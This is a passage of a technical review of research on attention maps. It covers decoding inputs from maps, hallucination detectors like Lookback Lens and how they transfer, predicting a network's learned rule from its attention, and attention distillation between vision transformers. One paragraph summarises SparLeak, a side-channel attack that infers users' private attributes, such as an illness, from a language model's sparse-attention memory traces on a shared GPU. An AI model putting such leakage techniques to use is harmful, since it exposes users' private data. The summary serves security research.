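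They conclude that ordinary attention weights contain a measure of word importance that does not depend on the model. A receiver can use this measure, but it may reflect only the texts, since "brilliant" is a good clue to a favourable review whichever network processes it. But the BiLSTM could also have used context to give "brilliant" less weight in "far from brilliant", in which case the weights would contain some of the results of its processing. To separate these explanations, researchers could replace every borrowed weight with the same word's average weight across all training texts. If the score stayed at 0.905, the receiver would have needed only a list of informative words.

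### Clues from the surface of the input

A receiver may not even need outlines or grammar, because the size of an attention map gives the number of tokens. The film-review sentences that Wiegreffe and Pinter used average 19 tokens and the anaemia notes 2,188, so a receiver could tell maps of the two kinds of text apart without using the attention weights.

Separator tokens also mark where each paragraph ends, because in some layers they show up as heavy columns in the attention map. Clark and colleagues gave BERT pairs of paragraphs, usually 128 tokens in all, with a separator after each paragraph. Evenly spread attention would give the two separators about 1/64 of the total, but in layers 6 to 10 they got more than half. In the deepest layers, heads often attend to full stops and commas instead. Other heads mostly attend to the previous or next word, whatever it is.

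Every decoding experiment needs a second receiver that gets the input, or just its surface features, but no map. These features could be the length and the positions of separators and punctuation marks for text, or a silhouette or thumbnail for pictures. The second receiver should be of the same kind as the one that gets the maps and have as many training examples. Only the margin by which the receiver with maps does better is evidence that the map adds anything. This comparison differs from the control tasks that researchers use with probes, which measure how much a probe can memorise. A receiver that relies on sentence length is not memorising, and its success carries over to new examples.

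Liang and colleagues removed several of these clues in an experiment on recognising texts. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, to identify which of 1,000 sentences had produced a map. It trained on averaged maps from four language models and was tested on maps from a model in a different family. To hide the length, the researchers kept the first 50 words of each sentence and resized every map to 50 × 50. Resizing put small values above the diagonal, where a model that predicts the next word has only zeros. These values could have revealed the number of tokens, so the researchers set them back to zero.

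In a repeat of the experiment with film reviews, accuracy ranged from 79.5% to 97.0% across six new models, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Training a receiver was hardly necessary, since a standard measure of image similarity picked the right text from another model's 1,000 maps in 83% to 96% of cases for three models that predict the next word. The classifier's accuracy fell below 1% when the source models' weights were randomised, so how each model splits words into tokens cannot explain the result.

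If trained models put heavy weight on commas and full stops, their attention maps could still identify a text by where its punctuation falls. Five punctuation marks can fall among 50 positions in about 2.1 million ways, more than enough to distinguish 1,000 texts. The control that uses models with random weights would not detect this problem, because those models have not learned to single out punctuation. Training a classifier on only the positions of punctuation marks would detect it.

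The test also rewards the receiver for ignoring differences between senders, because maps from all of them have to lead to the same answer. Success on the test shows that trained language models distribute attention over a text in similar ways, but not what any one of them did differently.

Input can leak from much less than a full attention map. Many recent language models save time with sparse attention, which selects a small share of the tokens and ignores the rest. *SparLeak* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a spy program on the same graphics processor to observe traces of which parts of memory a model was accessing. From these traces it roughly estimated which tokens the model had selected, without seeing any attention weights. It inferred private attributes of users' questions, such as an illness, with an average success rate of 90.9%, and recovered the model's responses at a rate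 of 87.3%. The attack relies on a fixed, publicly known prompt that precedes every question, and on advance training with examples. The positions of the zeros in a sparse map may therefore reveal a good deal about the input, provided they change with it.

Researchers who want to reconstruct a network's full input usually start from its internal vectors, which represent the content that attention maps leave out. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) trains a network to reconstruct an image from a frozen vision model's features, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) recovers the exact tokens from a language model's last layer.

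### From the input to the computation

The choice of label largely determines which kind of information an experiment can recover. Wang and colleagues trained their DenseNet on the true categories of the photographs, but their standard sender misclassified about a quarter of its 50,000 test photographs. If the sender mistook a garbage truck for a fire engine, the correct answer for the DenseNet was still "garbage truck". Training the receiver to name the sender's answer instead, and testing it on those mistakes, would better show whether it can recover that answer. This experiment would still need a comparison with a receiver that gets only the photographs, because a truck that looks like a fire engine may mislead both networks.

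Conditional usable information expresses the same requirement if the known attribute is the whole input. It then measures how much a map improves the receiver's prediction of the sender's answer when the receiver already has the photograph. The Shannon version of this quantity is zero for anyone who also knows the sender's weights, because they could run the sender on the photograph. The question therefore makes sense only for receivers with limited knowledge and computing power.

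In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) used the correctness of the sender's answer as the label. The senders were three StarCoder2 models, which complete computer code. The researchers first trained a vision transformer on 72 million attention maps to fill in the half of each map that was hidden. Networks trained on one StarCoder2 model's maps could also fill in maps from the other two, with errors 5% to 40% larger than those of a network trained on the target model's own maps.

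A few tokens get most of the attention, so the researchers replaced each attention weight with its logarithm before training. Without this step, the network failed to reconstruct the hidden parts. The Princeton receivers may have had similar trouble with the faint maps of control senders.

To predict whether a completion was correct, Katzy and colleagues sorted each head's maps into groups of similar patterns and gave the list of groups to a classifier based on decision trees. Half of the 10,000 examples for each task were correct completions. For several tasks, including variable names and text strings, the classifier was right 55% to 60% of the time. Its highest accuracy, just over 70%, was in judging whether the largest model had correctly predicted the end of a line.

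These scores are above chance, but the classifier may have detected difficult code instead of a failing computation. The study does not report the relevant comparison, a classifier that sees the code but no maps. The researchers also switched off the heads that had mattered most to the classifier and ran the largest model on 2,000 line endings, half of which it had originally predicted correctly. Correct predictions rose by at most 271, or 13.6% of the 2,000. Switching off random heads only made performance decline gradually. The maps had thus helped to identify heads that affect the answer. However, the gain is the best result over many different numbers of heads, and switching off several hundred of the heads that mattered most to the classifier made the model fail completely.

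Another experiment shows how much of such a score can come from the type of input. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tests models that answer questions about audio-visual input containing misleading speech or text. A classifier predicted from attention whether an answer was correct, for classes of answer absent from its training. The baseline was the same classifier trained on labels shuffled within each class, which preserves each class's share of correct answers.

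| Interference and question | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, question about sound | 74.65% | 61.62% |
| Speech, question about the picture | 48.44% | 47.09% |
| Written text, question about sound | 70.86% | 69.73% |
| Written text, question about the picture | 71.61% | 61.76% |

The classifier scored 70.86%, but it scored almost the same with shuffled labels, which suggests that it was mostly recognising kinds of examples on which the model tends to do well. Attention added 10 to 13 points in the two cases where the interference and the question concerned the same sense.

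Whether a text was in a model's training data also depends on the sender, since the same text may be in one model's data and not in another's. *AttenMIA* (2026) tries to detect this from how attention patterns change between layers and heads, and how they shift when some words are dropped or replaced. Comparing a text with an altered copy removes some of the differences between texts. Others may remain, for instance if the training texts are older or more formulaic, and a classifier given only the texts could measure their effect.

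A test can also hold the input constant. Suppose two image classifiers disagree about 200 photographs, and for each photograph one answers "golf ball" and the other "truck". A receiver gets one classifier's attention map and has to name that classifier's answer. Both classifiers had the same photograph, so a receiver that recovers only the photograph would be right half the time. A receiver could still do better by recognising which classifier made the map and learning how that classifier tends to answer, so the test should use maps from classifiers that the receiver was not trained on.

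## Hallucination detectors that carry over from one language model to another

In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a detector of contextual hallucinations on one language model's attention maps and then applied it to another's. Contextual hallucinations are statements in a model's output that the source text does not support, such as a price given in a summary but not in the original article. The detector's only input is numbers computed from the attention maps.

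### The lookback ratio

For every token that the model writes, each head has a lookback ratio:

LR = A_context / (A_context + A_new)

A_context is the head's average weight on each token of the context, which consists of the source text and the instructions. A_new is its average weight on each token the model has written. Suppose the context has 200 tokens, the model has written 50, and a head puts 0.6 of its weight on the context and 0.4 on the new text. The averages are 0.6/200 = 0.003 and 0.4/50 = 0.008, so the ratio is 0.003/(0.003 + 0.008), or about 0.27. A head that spread its weight evenly over all 250 tokens would have a ratio of 0.5. This head therefore favours the new text per token, even though most of its total weight falls on the context.

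LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, has 1,024 heads and so produces 1,024 ratios per token. The detector averages them over a passage and passes the resulting list v to a logistic regression:

P(supported) = σ(w · v + b)

Training sets one weight per head (the list w) and a constant b, and σ converts the sum into a probability. To get training examples, Chuang and colleagues had the model summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o then marked the unsupported passages and judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers to be correct. Human reviewers agreed with its judgements on 97% of sampled summaries and 94% of sampled answers.

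The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUROC), here the chance that the detector ranks a random supported passage above a random unsupported one. On passages that GPT-4o had already marked out, a detector trained on answers scored 0.853 on summaries, and one trained on summaries scored 0.820 on answers. In practice nobody marks out the passages in advance, so the detector has to classify every window of, say, eight tokens. On windows, the scores fell to 0.661 and 0.660. A similar classifier that used the model's hidden states from layer 28 did about as well on marked passages (0.836 and 0.847) but worse on windows (0.577 and 0.588).

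Position may explain some of the difference between marked passages and windows. If the head in the example always puts 0.6 of its weight on the context, its ratio is 0.07 after 10 new tokens, 0.27 after 50 and 0.60 after 200. The ratio therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the model has generated, even when the head's division of attention never changes. Each supported passage was either a whole response or the text before the first unsupported passage or after the last one, so supported and unsupported passages probably differed in position and length.

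### From 1,024 heads to 1,600

LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, a larger model in the same series, has 1,600 heads, which do not pair up in any obvious way with those of the 7B model. Chuang and colleagues therefore ran both models on the same texts and fitted a linear regression to estimate the 7B model's ratios from the 13B model's. They then applied the detector trained on the 7B model to these estimates. In each table cell, the first figure is for marked passages and the second is for eight-token windows.

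| Detector | Trained on answers, tested on summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on answers | Trained and tested on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 13B maps, tested on 13B maps | 0.840 / 0.604 | 0.843 / 0.608 | 0.933 / 0.637 |
| Trained on 7B maps, tested on 13B maps | 0.735 / 0.588 | 0.782 / 0.605 | 0.806 / 0.624 |
| Small text classifier with the same kind of training data | 0.551 / 0.530 | 0.710 / 0.649 | – |

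A much more heavily trained text-based model, which learned from about 731,000 examples to judge whether one text supports another, scored 0.766 / 0.571 on summaries and 0.586 / 0.618 on answers. Chuang and colleagues tested both text-based baselines on responses from the 7B model.

The detector carried over to some extent. On marked passages it scored 0.061 to 0.127 lower than a detector trained on the 13B model's own maps, but still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. On windows it scored at most 0.016 lower, though there the same-model detector was itself not far above 0.5. Chuang and colleagues write that transfer between models comes closer to the same-model result when the task also stays the same. Their marked-passage scores show the opposite, since the largest drop (0.127) occurred when the detector was trained and tested on answers.

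Text-based detectors sometimes outperformed the transferred detector. The heavily trained one scored higher on marked passages in summaries (0.766 to 0.735), and the small classifier scored higher on windows in answers (0.649 to 0.605). The transferred detector outperformed both on marked passages in answers, so the attention maps may add information that these classifiers miss, though a stronger text classifier might catch it.

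### What the regression supplies

Chuang and colleagues describe the detector as transferring without retraining. Its 1,024 weights do stay fixed, but the regression has to learn a table M of 1,024 × 1,600 numbers, about 1.6 million, and a list of constants c. If r is the list of 13B ratios, the complete detector computes

score = w · (Mr + c) + b = (Mᵀw) · r + (w · c + b)

This is another linear detector, with one weight for each of the 13B model's 1,600 heads. Because the regression uses ordinary least squares, estimating all 1,024 ratios and then combining them gives the same result as estimating their combination directly. The head mapping is therefore equivalent to training a new detector on the 13B maps to predict the old detector's scores. It needs no new labels, but it does need both models' maps for the same texts.

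Success therefore requires only that some weighted sum of the 13B ratios rises and falls with the 7B detector's score. The heads in one model don't need counterparts in the other. Position in the response would produce such a correlation by itself, because it affects the ratios in both models. Researchers could check for this by predicting the 7B detector's scores from surface features alone, such as position, length and the number of words shared with the source. If these predictions also scored about 0.78 on answers, the 13B model's attention would have contributed very little.

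The regression may also have had too few examples. If each of the 1,000 summaries was one example, the regression had fewer examples than its 1,600 input ratios, and could have fitted the training data perfectly without learning a reliable mapping. In that case, more paired texts might improve the transfer, and they would be easy to collect because they need no labels.

The two models also belong to the same series and share a basic design, a tokenizer and much the same training, so their attention could be unusually similar. When Liang and colleagues identified texts from averaged maps, they tested a classifier on models from new families, and a hallucination detector should be tested in a similar way.

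### The writer's maps and an observer's maps

Given the same prompt, a language model that predicts the next word computes the same attention maps when it rereads its own text as when it wrote it. The original 7B detector therefore had access to the attention that produced each statement. Chuang and colleagues ran the 13B model on responses that the 7B model had written, so that both models processed the same content. The 13B model's maps could show how it processed an unsupported statement, but not how the statement arose. The researchers had argued that attention weights mean more when the model generated the text itself.

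Another experiment used the 13B model as the writer. At each step it sampled eight possible continuations of eight tokens, and a detector picked the one it rated best supported. Without a detector, 52.9% of the model's summaries of BBC articles were correct. The detector trained on the 7B model's news summaries raised that share by 3.2 points, and the heavily trained text-based model raised it by 6.7. With the 7B model as the writer, the same detector had raised the share by 9.6 points, from 49.0% to 58.6%. It brought no significant improvement when both the model and the task changed, from summaries to questions.

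Later studies have mostly used observers, partly because companies rarely give outsiders access to the internals of their best models. These studies include *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025), *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) and *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026). The table shows what changed between training and testing in each study.

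| Test | Writer of the text | Source of the maps | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues, first test | LLaMA-2-7B | The writer | The task |
| Chuang and colleagues, head mapping | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | The source of the maps, and in two of three cases the task |
| Ogasa and Arase | Six language models | Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B | Only the individual texts |
| O'Neill and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemma-2-9B | The news dataset |
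| Volodichev and colleagues | Various | Qwen3-8B | The dataset |

Only the head mapping transferred a trained detector from one model's attention maps to another's. The other studies can show that observers' maps are useful, or that a detector works on new kinds of text, but each new observer needed a detector trained from scratch.

### Attention within the response

Ogasa and Arase computed three features for each token of a response in each attention head: the average weight it gets from other tokens in the response, how evenly that weight is spread among them, and how evenly the token spreads its own attention. They measured evenness by entropy, which is highest when all weights are equal. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so each token gets 3,072 numbers, which a small transformer uses to label the token as supported or not. The responses come from RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators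 marked the unsupported passages. The scores below are F1 for individual tokens, with Llama-3-8B as the observer.

| Detector | Answers to questions | Descriptions of businesses from data | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attention features | 0.563 | 0.553 | 0.427 |
| The same, with each weight multiplied by vector length | 0.556 | 0.552 | 0.445 |
| Llama-3-8B itself, fine-tuned to mark unsupported passages | 0.597 | 0.504 | 0.416 |
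| Lookback Lens, eight-token windows | 0.205 | 0.006 | 0.000 |

The second row uses the correction by Kobayashi and colleagues, which accounts for the vectors that the weights multiply. The correction helped on summaries but not elsewhere, so using the plain maps without it doesn't seem to hurt detection much. Qwen2.5-7B's maps gave similar scores on two of the tasks and a lower one on questions (0.506).

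Lookback Lens did so badly because it labelled almost every token "supported". Its ratios may still have contained information. Only 2.9% of the tokens in the summaries were unsupported, and 4.1 to 5.0% in the other tasks. When errors are this rare, a classifier that flags a token only if it estimates the probability of an error at over 50% may flag almost nothing. Its F1 is then near zero, even if it ranks the tokens well. The earlier results can't be compared directly with these because they use AUROC, which doesn't depend on such a threshold. Ogasa and Arase suggest that long source texts were also a problem for the ratios.

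Their own features leave out all attention to the source text. The source can still influence them, because earlier layers have already carried information from it into the response tokens. But the detector might also recognise phrases typical of invented details. Its results varied widely by task. It found 64.7% of the tokens that plainly contradicted the source in the business descriptions, but only 4.0% in answers to questions, where it found 74.4% of plainly baseless additions.

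### An observer with little signal in its heads

O'Neill and colleagues trained a linear probe on an observer model's residual stream, the vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. The probe used the vector at the final full stop to predict whether the last sentence agreed with the rest of the text. With Gemma-2-9B as the observer, it reached F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news summaries. It scored 0.75 on ContraTales, a set of stories whose endings may contradict an earlier fact (for example, a bald man goes for a haircut).

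They also trained Lookback Lens on the observer's own maps. It was the best of the four baselines on news, 5 to 8 points behind the probe, but scored only 0.48 on the stories. If half the endings were contradictory, calling every ending contradictory would have scored 0.67. Lookback Lens's ratios measure how much attention goes to the context, and the observer may attend normally to a sentence that the story's ending contradicts.

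To find out which parts of the observer produced the probe's score, the team multiplied each part's output by the gradient of the score at that point. They averaged the results over the last sentence in the 100 examples that the probe rated most likely to be hallucinations. The averages for attention heads fluctuated around zero, and the highest-ranking heads differed between datasets. The feed-forward layers had a stable pattern. For a probe on layer 10, layers 7 and 8 raised the score and layer 9 lowered it in all three datasets.

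O'Neill and colleagues conclude that attention offers no stable signal of hallucination in their setup. Their conclusion covers only the heads' contributions to one probe. The maps can still be informative, since a detector that used only the maps did well on the news summaries. The contribution of a head that raises the probe's score in some sentences and lowers it in others would average out to zero. Heads may also gather the facts that a feed-forward layer then compares, in which case most of the measured contribution would come from the feed-forward layer.

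The high news scores need some caution too. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the supported and the unsupported sentences, but with different instructions, and the team acknowledges that the probe may have picked up differences in style. Chuang and colleagues had avoided an existing dataset, HaluEval, because they feared that a classifier would learn to recognise how its examples were made. Volodichev and colleagues later confirmed this problem by showing that answer length in words alone gives an AUROC of 0.970 on HaluEval's 10,000 answers.

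The observer's own abilities also matter. When the team trained Gemma-2-9B further on 1,000 stories with correct endings, a new probe on it scored 0.89 instead of 0.75. The test texts were the same kind as before, so the improvement came from how the observer processed them.

### Transfer from one dataset to another

Volodichev and colleagues examined how informative an observer's attention is and how well detectors work on new datasets. Current software computes attention in small blocks and never stores the whole map, so they calculated summary statistics during or just after this computation. For Qwen3-8B, this slowed processing by 16% for 2,000-token texts and 1.4% for 35,000-token texts.

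One set of statistics was based on the columns of the maps. For each head, it recorded the largest average weights that single tokens got from the response, and then condensed the values from all heads to 64 numbers. A linear classifier on these numbers, trained and tested on the same dataset, compared as follows with classifiers on Qwen3-8B's hidden states and on the words of the answer alone (AUROC):

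| Input to the classifier | RAGTruth questions | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention statistics | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.803 |
| Hidden states | 0.862 | 0.846 | 0.804 |
| Words of the answer alone | 0.726 | 0.663 | 0.658 |

Attention was therefore about as informative as hidden states, and both were clearly better than the answer's wording. Even an observer with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.866, 0.801 and 0.780 with attention statistics. The comparison doesn't include a classifier of the same size that takes both the source text and the answer as input, but the researchers did give both to nine language models and ask for a verdict. The best, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 0.909, 0.859 and 0.786.

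A separate experiment tested published detectors on the six datasets in HaluBench, after the researchers removed most of HaluEval's length clue. Qwen3-8B reread all the answers. The researchers chose each method's settings using about 150 labelled examples from one dataset, then tested the method on all six. The averages in the table are calculated from the published AUROC scores.

| Method | What it chooses from labelled examples | Same dataset | Other five datasets |
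|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | Nothing | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| INTRYGUE | How many induction heads to use | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| INTRYGUE's attention component alone | How many induction heads to use | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| LLM-Check | A layer | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| TOHA | Heads | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Variant of Lookback Lens | Up to 10 heads | 0.66 | 0.51 |

RAUQ uses the weight that each token puts on the one before it. It learns nothing from labels, so transfer could hardly reduce its performance. INTRYGUE combines attention with the model's uncertainty about the next token, so it doesn't use attention alone. It relies on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Researchers can identify these heads by running a model on repeated random text, without any examples of hallucinations. The methods that chose heads or a layer by their results on one dataset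 lost more performance in transfer, and the Lookback Lens variant did no better than guessing.

Some scores were stable but poor. INTRYGUE scored 0.89 to 0.92 on two datasets when its settings were chosen on the same dataset, but on DROP, which has many questions that require counting or arithmetic, it scored between 0.38 and 0.41 whichever dataset was used to choose them. A score below 0.5 means that it ranked most pairs the wrong way round. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, no method scored above 0.53. Each dataset has only 138 to 166 test examples, so most individual scores are uncertain by about ±0.09, and the averages are more reliable than the differences between individual scores.

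The result for the Lookback Lens variant is weak evidence about the original detector, because the variant averages the ratios of at most ten heads, while the original gives every head its own weight. When Chuang and colleagues moved the original detector from answers to summaries, it scored 0.853 with all heads, 0.828 with the 100 most heavily weighted heads, and 0.712 with only the top ten. They also found that some heads show the opposite pattern, with more attention to the new text indicating a supported statement. In a plain average, the effects of the two kinds of head partly cancel. The variant still scored only 0.48 when its settings were chosen on all six datasets together, which suggests that averaging a few heads is too crude for such varied texts.

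### Predicting how a model will treat new inputs

The detectors above judge individual texts. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether attention patterns reveal which rule a network has learned. All their networks processed the same kind of input, so differences in attention had to come from what each network did with it. This makes the experiment a better test of whether a network's computation can be read from its attention than one in which every text has its own label.

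They trained 270 transformers, with one to three layers and two or four heads per layer, to classify strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like "())". A network could therefore classify all of them correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. The two rules disagree only on strings like ")(", which have equal numbers but improper nesting, and the training data included none of these. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on the kinds of strings used in training. On strings like ")(", most followed one of the two rules quite consistently, while a few relied only on the first bracket.

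The researchers then looked for heads that track where the nesting breaks down. In "())", closing brackets first outnumber opening ones at the third position. A head counted as tracking if, on at least 80% of the relevant strings, it gave all such positions more weight than the others, or all of them less, when the network computed its output. Networks with at least one tracking head on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new strings. This held among both two-layer and three-layer networks. Predictions of whether a network would apply the rule also improved when they used attention in addition to the network's size and training settings.

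This method defines a head by what it does, not by its layer or position, so researchers can apply the definition to any network in the population without a head mapping like the one between the two LLaMA models. INTRYGUE's induction heads have the same advantage.

A head's attention pattern may predict that a network will follow the nesting rule without helping it do so. Li and colleagues replaced all attention with equal weights and tested the networks again on the new strings. Networks whose heads had consistently favoured the positions where the nesting breaks down then followed the rule less often. A second type of head favours those positions only when the string also ends at such a position, and otherwise favours the rest. Networks with this type followed the rule more often after the change, so the pattern had interfered with the rule despite predicting it. On familiar strings, the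 same change lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so testing on those alone would have suggested that attention patterns hardly mattered.

The team found a similar correlation in 79 small language models that turned English statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the models had to move "does" to the front. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb always gave the same result as moving the main one. On new sentences where the results differed, models with an attention head that concentrated on the main auxiliary usually moved that verb, as correct English requires. Removing this attention pattern left their behaviour essentially unchanged.

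In both settings, the researchers knew the possible rules in advance and could train many networks to see which patterns went with which rule. For a large language model, they would have neither a short list of rules nor hundreds of comparable models. Li and colleagues also expect individual heads to matter less in larger models, which would make it harder to find a pattern that identifies the rule.

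## Training one vision model on another's attention maps

In attention transfer, one network, called the student, uses the attention maps of another, called the teacher, to learn a task of its own, usually sorting photographs into categories.

Zagoruyko and Komodakis introduced the term "attention transfer" in 2016 for convolutional networks. These networks compute no attention weights, so the maps showed how strongly a network's units responded at each place in a picture. In 2020, MiniLM used the attention weights of transformers to train smaller language models. Much of this work used maps to help a student network imitate its teacher. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, asked whether a student needed anything from a pre-trained teacher besides its attention maps.

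### Attention copy and attention distillation

They tested two procedures. In both, the student starts with random weights and the teacher's weights stay frozen.

In attention copy, the teacher processes each picture and the student uses the teacher's maps in place of its own. If A_T is the teacher's map for one head and V_S holds the student's value vectors, the output of the student's head is A_T V_S. The student has to learn everything else, including its value matrices and feed-forward layers. The method is useful as an experiment but impractical, because the teacher must still run alongside the student after training.

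In attention distillation, the student computes its own maps, and training penalises it when they differ from the teacher's:

L = L_task + λ · Σ H(A_T, A_S)

The sum runs over the layers, and λ sets the weight of the attention-map term relative to the task loss. H is the cross-entropy, which for row i of a map is −Σⱼ A_T(i, j) log A_S(i, j), averaged over rows and heads. After training, the student works without the teacher.

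The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of weights is from another, and is zero only when the two are identical:

KL(A_T ‖ A_S) = Σⱼ A_T(i, j) log [A_T(i, j) / A_S(i, j)]

The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the teacher's row. That entropy doesn't depend on the student, so training the student on the KL divergence or the cross-entropy produces the same gradients, as Ponnock (2026) notes in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Suppose the teacher's row is the one for "barked" in the toy sentence, (0.04, 0.81, 0.11, 0.04). The divergence is 0.72 nats for a student with 0.25 in every position and 0.018 nats for a student with (0.06, 0.73, 0.15, 0.06).

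### How much the maps are worth

For their main test, Li and colleagues used a vision transformer with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer. The teacher had learned by masked autoencoding, in which a network learns to fill in hidden patches of photographs without category labels. They compared attention transfer with the usual method, fine-tuning, which starts from all the teacher's weights and continues training on the new task.

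| What the student gets from the teacher | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Nothing (training from scratch) | 83.0% |
| Maps, by copy | 85.1% |
| Maps, by distillation | 85.7% |
| All its weights (fine-tuning) | 85.7% |
| Maps of an untrained teacher, by copy | 72.7% |
| Maps of an untrained teacher, by distillation | 76.3% |

Distillation matched fine-tuning, and copy recovered 2.1 of the 2.7 points by which fine-tuning beat training from scratch. The last two rows provide the untrained-sender control that the Princeton test lacks. Maps from an untrained teacher did considerable harm, so the benefit must come from what the teacher learned, not just from having another network fix the student's maps.

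The student learned features of its own rather than simply rebuilding the teacher's. By a standard measure of similarity between networks' internal vectors, its features were about as unlike the fine-tuned network's as those of a network trained from scratch. The distilled student and the fine-tuned network also made different mistakes, and averaging their predictions raised accuracy to 86.3%.

In attention copy, the teacher also processes the test pictures, so its maps can reveal what the pictures show. A single row of a map can be enough to predict a photograph's category nearly a third of the time. Each patch's vector contains information about its position, so a head's output partly reflects which positions the weights favour. A student might therefore learn to recognise a golf ball from the pattern of the teacher's attention. Researchers could check this by giving a trained student a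 blank picture together with the teacher's maps of a real one. A distilled student computes its own maps from the test picture, so its 85.7% can't come from information in the teacher's maps of that picture.

Copying maps from only the last 15 of the 24 layers worked about as well as copying them from all 24, and copying more than 12 of the 16 heads brought little further benefit. Maps from later layers were more useful than maps from earlier ones. Copying only the teacher's queries and letting the student learn its own keys gave 85.6% accuracy, slightly better than copying whole maps. Li and colleagues suggest that this lets the student adapt its attention to the new task.

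Attention transfer helped less when the teacher had trained on different kinds of pictures from the student's. With a teacher trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, attention copy reached 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 85.2% for fine-tuning. The gap with fine-tuning was larger when an ImageNet teacher helped a student learn to identify species in iNaturalist 2017. Attention distillation reached 69.3% there, compared with 49.7% for training from scratch and 75.9% for fine-tuning.

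Attention copy also fell slightly below the baseline in some tests on ImageNet itself. With a teacher trained by the MoCo-v3 method, it reached 82.5%, half a point less than training from scratch. Two smaller students also ended up 0.2 and 0.5 points below their baseline. These differences may be noise, but they fit poorly with the paper's statement that attention transfer works for all pre-training methods.

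### Teachers whose maps do harm

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, found much clearer failures. They tested 20 pre-trained teachers from 11 families on students of the same size, trained each student for 20 epochs and averaged the results over three random seeds. Every student used the original vision transformer design, whatever its teacher's design. They counted a teacher as a failure if its student did worse than the same network trained from scratch.

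Seven families helped their students, by up to 13.9 points. The other four, DINOv2, a version of DINOv2 with extra "register" tokens, CLIP and BEiTv2, made their students worse under both copy and distillation. The largest loss, 5.1 points, came under copy from a DINOv2 model with registers. Twenty epochs is short (a small student trained from scratch reached only 63.1%), so the team extended distillation to 100 epochs for two successful and two failing teachers. The longer training did not change which teachers helped and which did harm.

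To find which part of the teacher caused the damage, the team initialized students with weights from either the teacher's attention blocks or its feed-forward blocks, then trained all the weights. Feed-forward weights from a small DINOv2 model raised accuracy by 3.9 points, while its attention weights lowered it by 1.6. CLIP showed the same pattern. The teachers had learned something useful, but a standard student could not benefit from what their attention blocks had learned.

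All four failing families have components that the standard student lacks. DINOv2, with or without registers, has LayerScale, which multiplies each block's output by learned factors before the network adds it to the tokens' vectors. CLIP normalises the vectors before the first layer. BEiTv2 has LayerScale and a relative position bias, which adds a learned number to each attention score depending on the two patches' relative positions. Qin and colleagues added the missing components to the students with random starting values, so the students got the teacher's design but none of its other learned weights. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with a student of the same design trained from scratch.

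| Teacher | Components added to the student | Copy | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | None | −3.2 | −1.5 |
| DINOv2, small | LayerScale | +13.7 | +10.2 |
| BEiTv2, base | None | −4.5 | −1.7 |
| BEiTv2, base | LayerScale | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| BEiTv2, base | Relative position bias | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| BEiTv2, base | Both | +17.9 | +10.2 |

All four families now helped their students. The components did not help by themselves. A small student with LayerScale reached only 60.1% when trained from scratch, compared with 63.1% for the standard design, so part of each gain comes from a lower baseline. Measured against the standard design, the student with LayerScale still gained 10.7 points from copy and 7.2 from distillation.

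Qin and colleagues attribute the failures to the student's inability to match the teacher's later maps. With the small DINOv2 teacher, a standard student matched the maps in the first nine layers almost perfectly, but those in its last three differed from the teacher's by 1.3 to 2.7 nats. Students with the missing components stayed close to the teacher in every layer. However, another of their experiments suggests that this is not the whole explanation, and that copying maps can hurt even a student that reproduces them accurately. When they distilled only the first nine layers, which a standard student can match, accuracy was still 3.2 points below training from scratch.

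The results for copy should bear on this point, since a student that copies maps doesn't have to learn to match them. But the paper describes copying in two ways. In one passage, the student's maps are identical to the teacher's, as in the 2024 study. In another, the student uses the frozen weights that produce the teacher's attention. These procedures differ because the same query and key matrices produce different maps when applied to another network's vectors. If the students used the teacher's weights, some may have failed only because matrices fitted to DINOv2's vectors don't suit a different network. This ambiguity doesn't affect the distillation results.

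Three other ways of penalising differences between maps produced the same split between families. How the teachers were trained did not predict failure, since CLIP and SigLIP2 both learned from captioned pictures but only CLIP failed. The failing teachers' maps were not obviously worse either. The final-layer maps of a DINOv2 model located objects better than those of a DeiT model of the same size (69.8% against 51.6% on a localisation test), yet only DeiT's helped a standard student.

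Researchers could also test whether the student has to match its teacher by giving a student LayerScale and training it on maps from DeiT, which lacks that component. If matching matters, DeiT's maps should help this student less than they help a standard one. If they help it as much or more, LayerScale may make students better at using maps from any teacher. Qin and colleagues propose a related experiment, pre-training two teachers that differ only in the component, but leave it to future work.

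### What a successful student inherits

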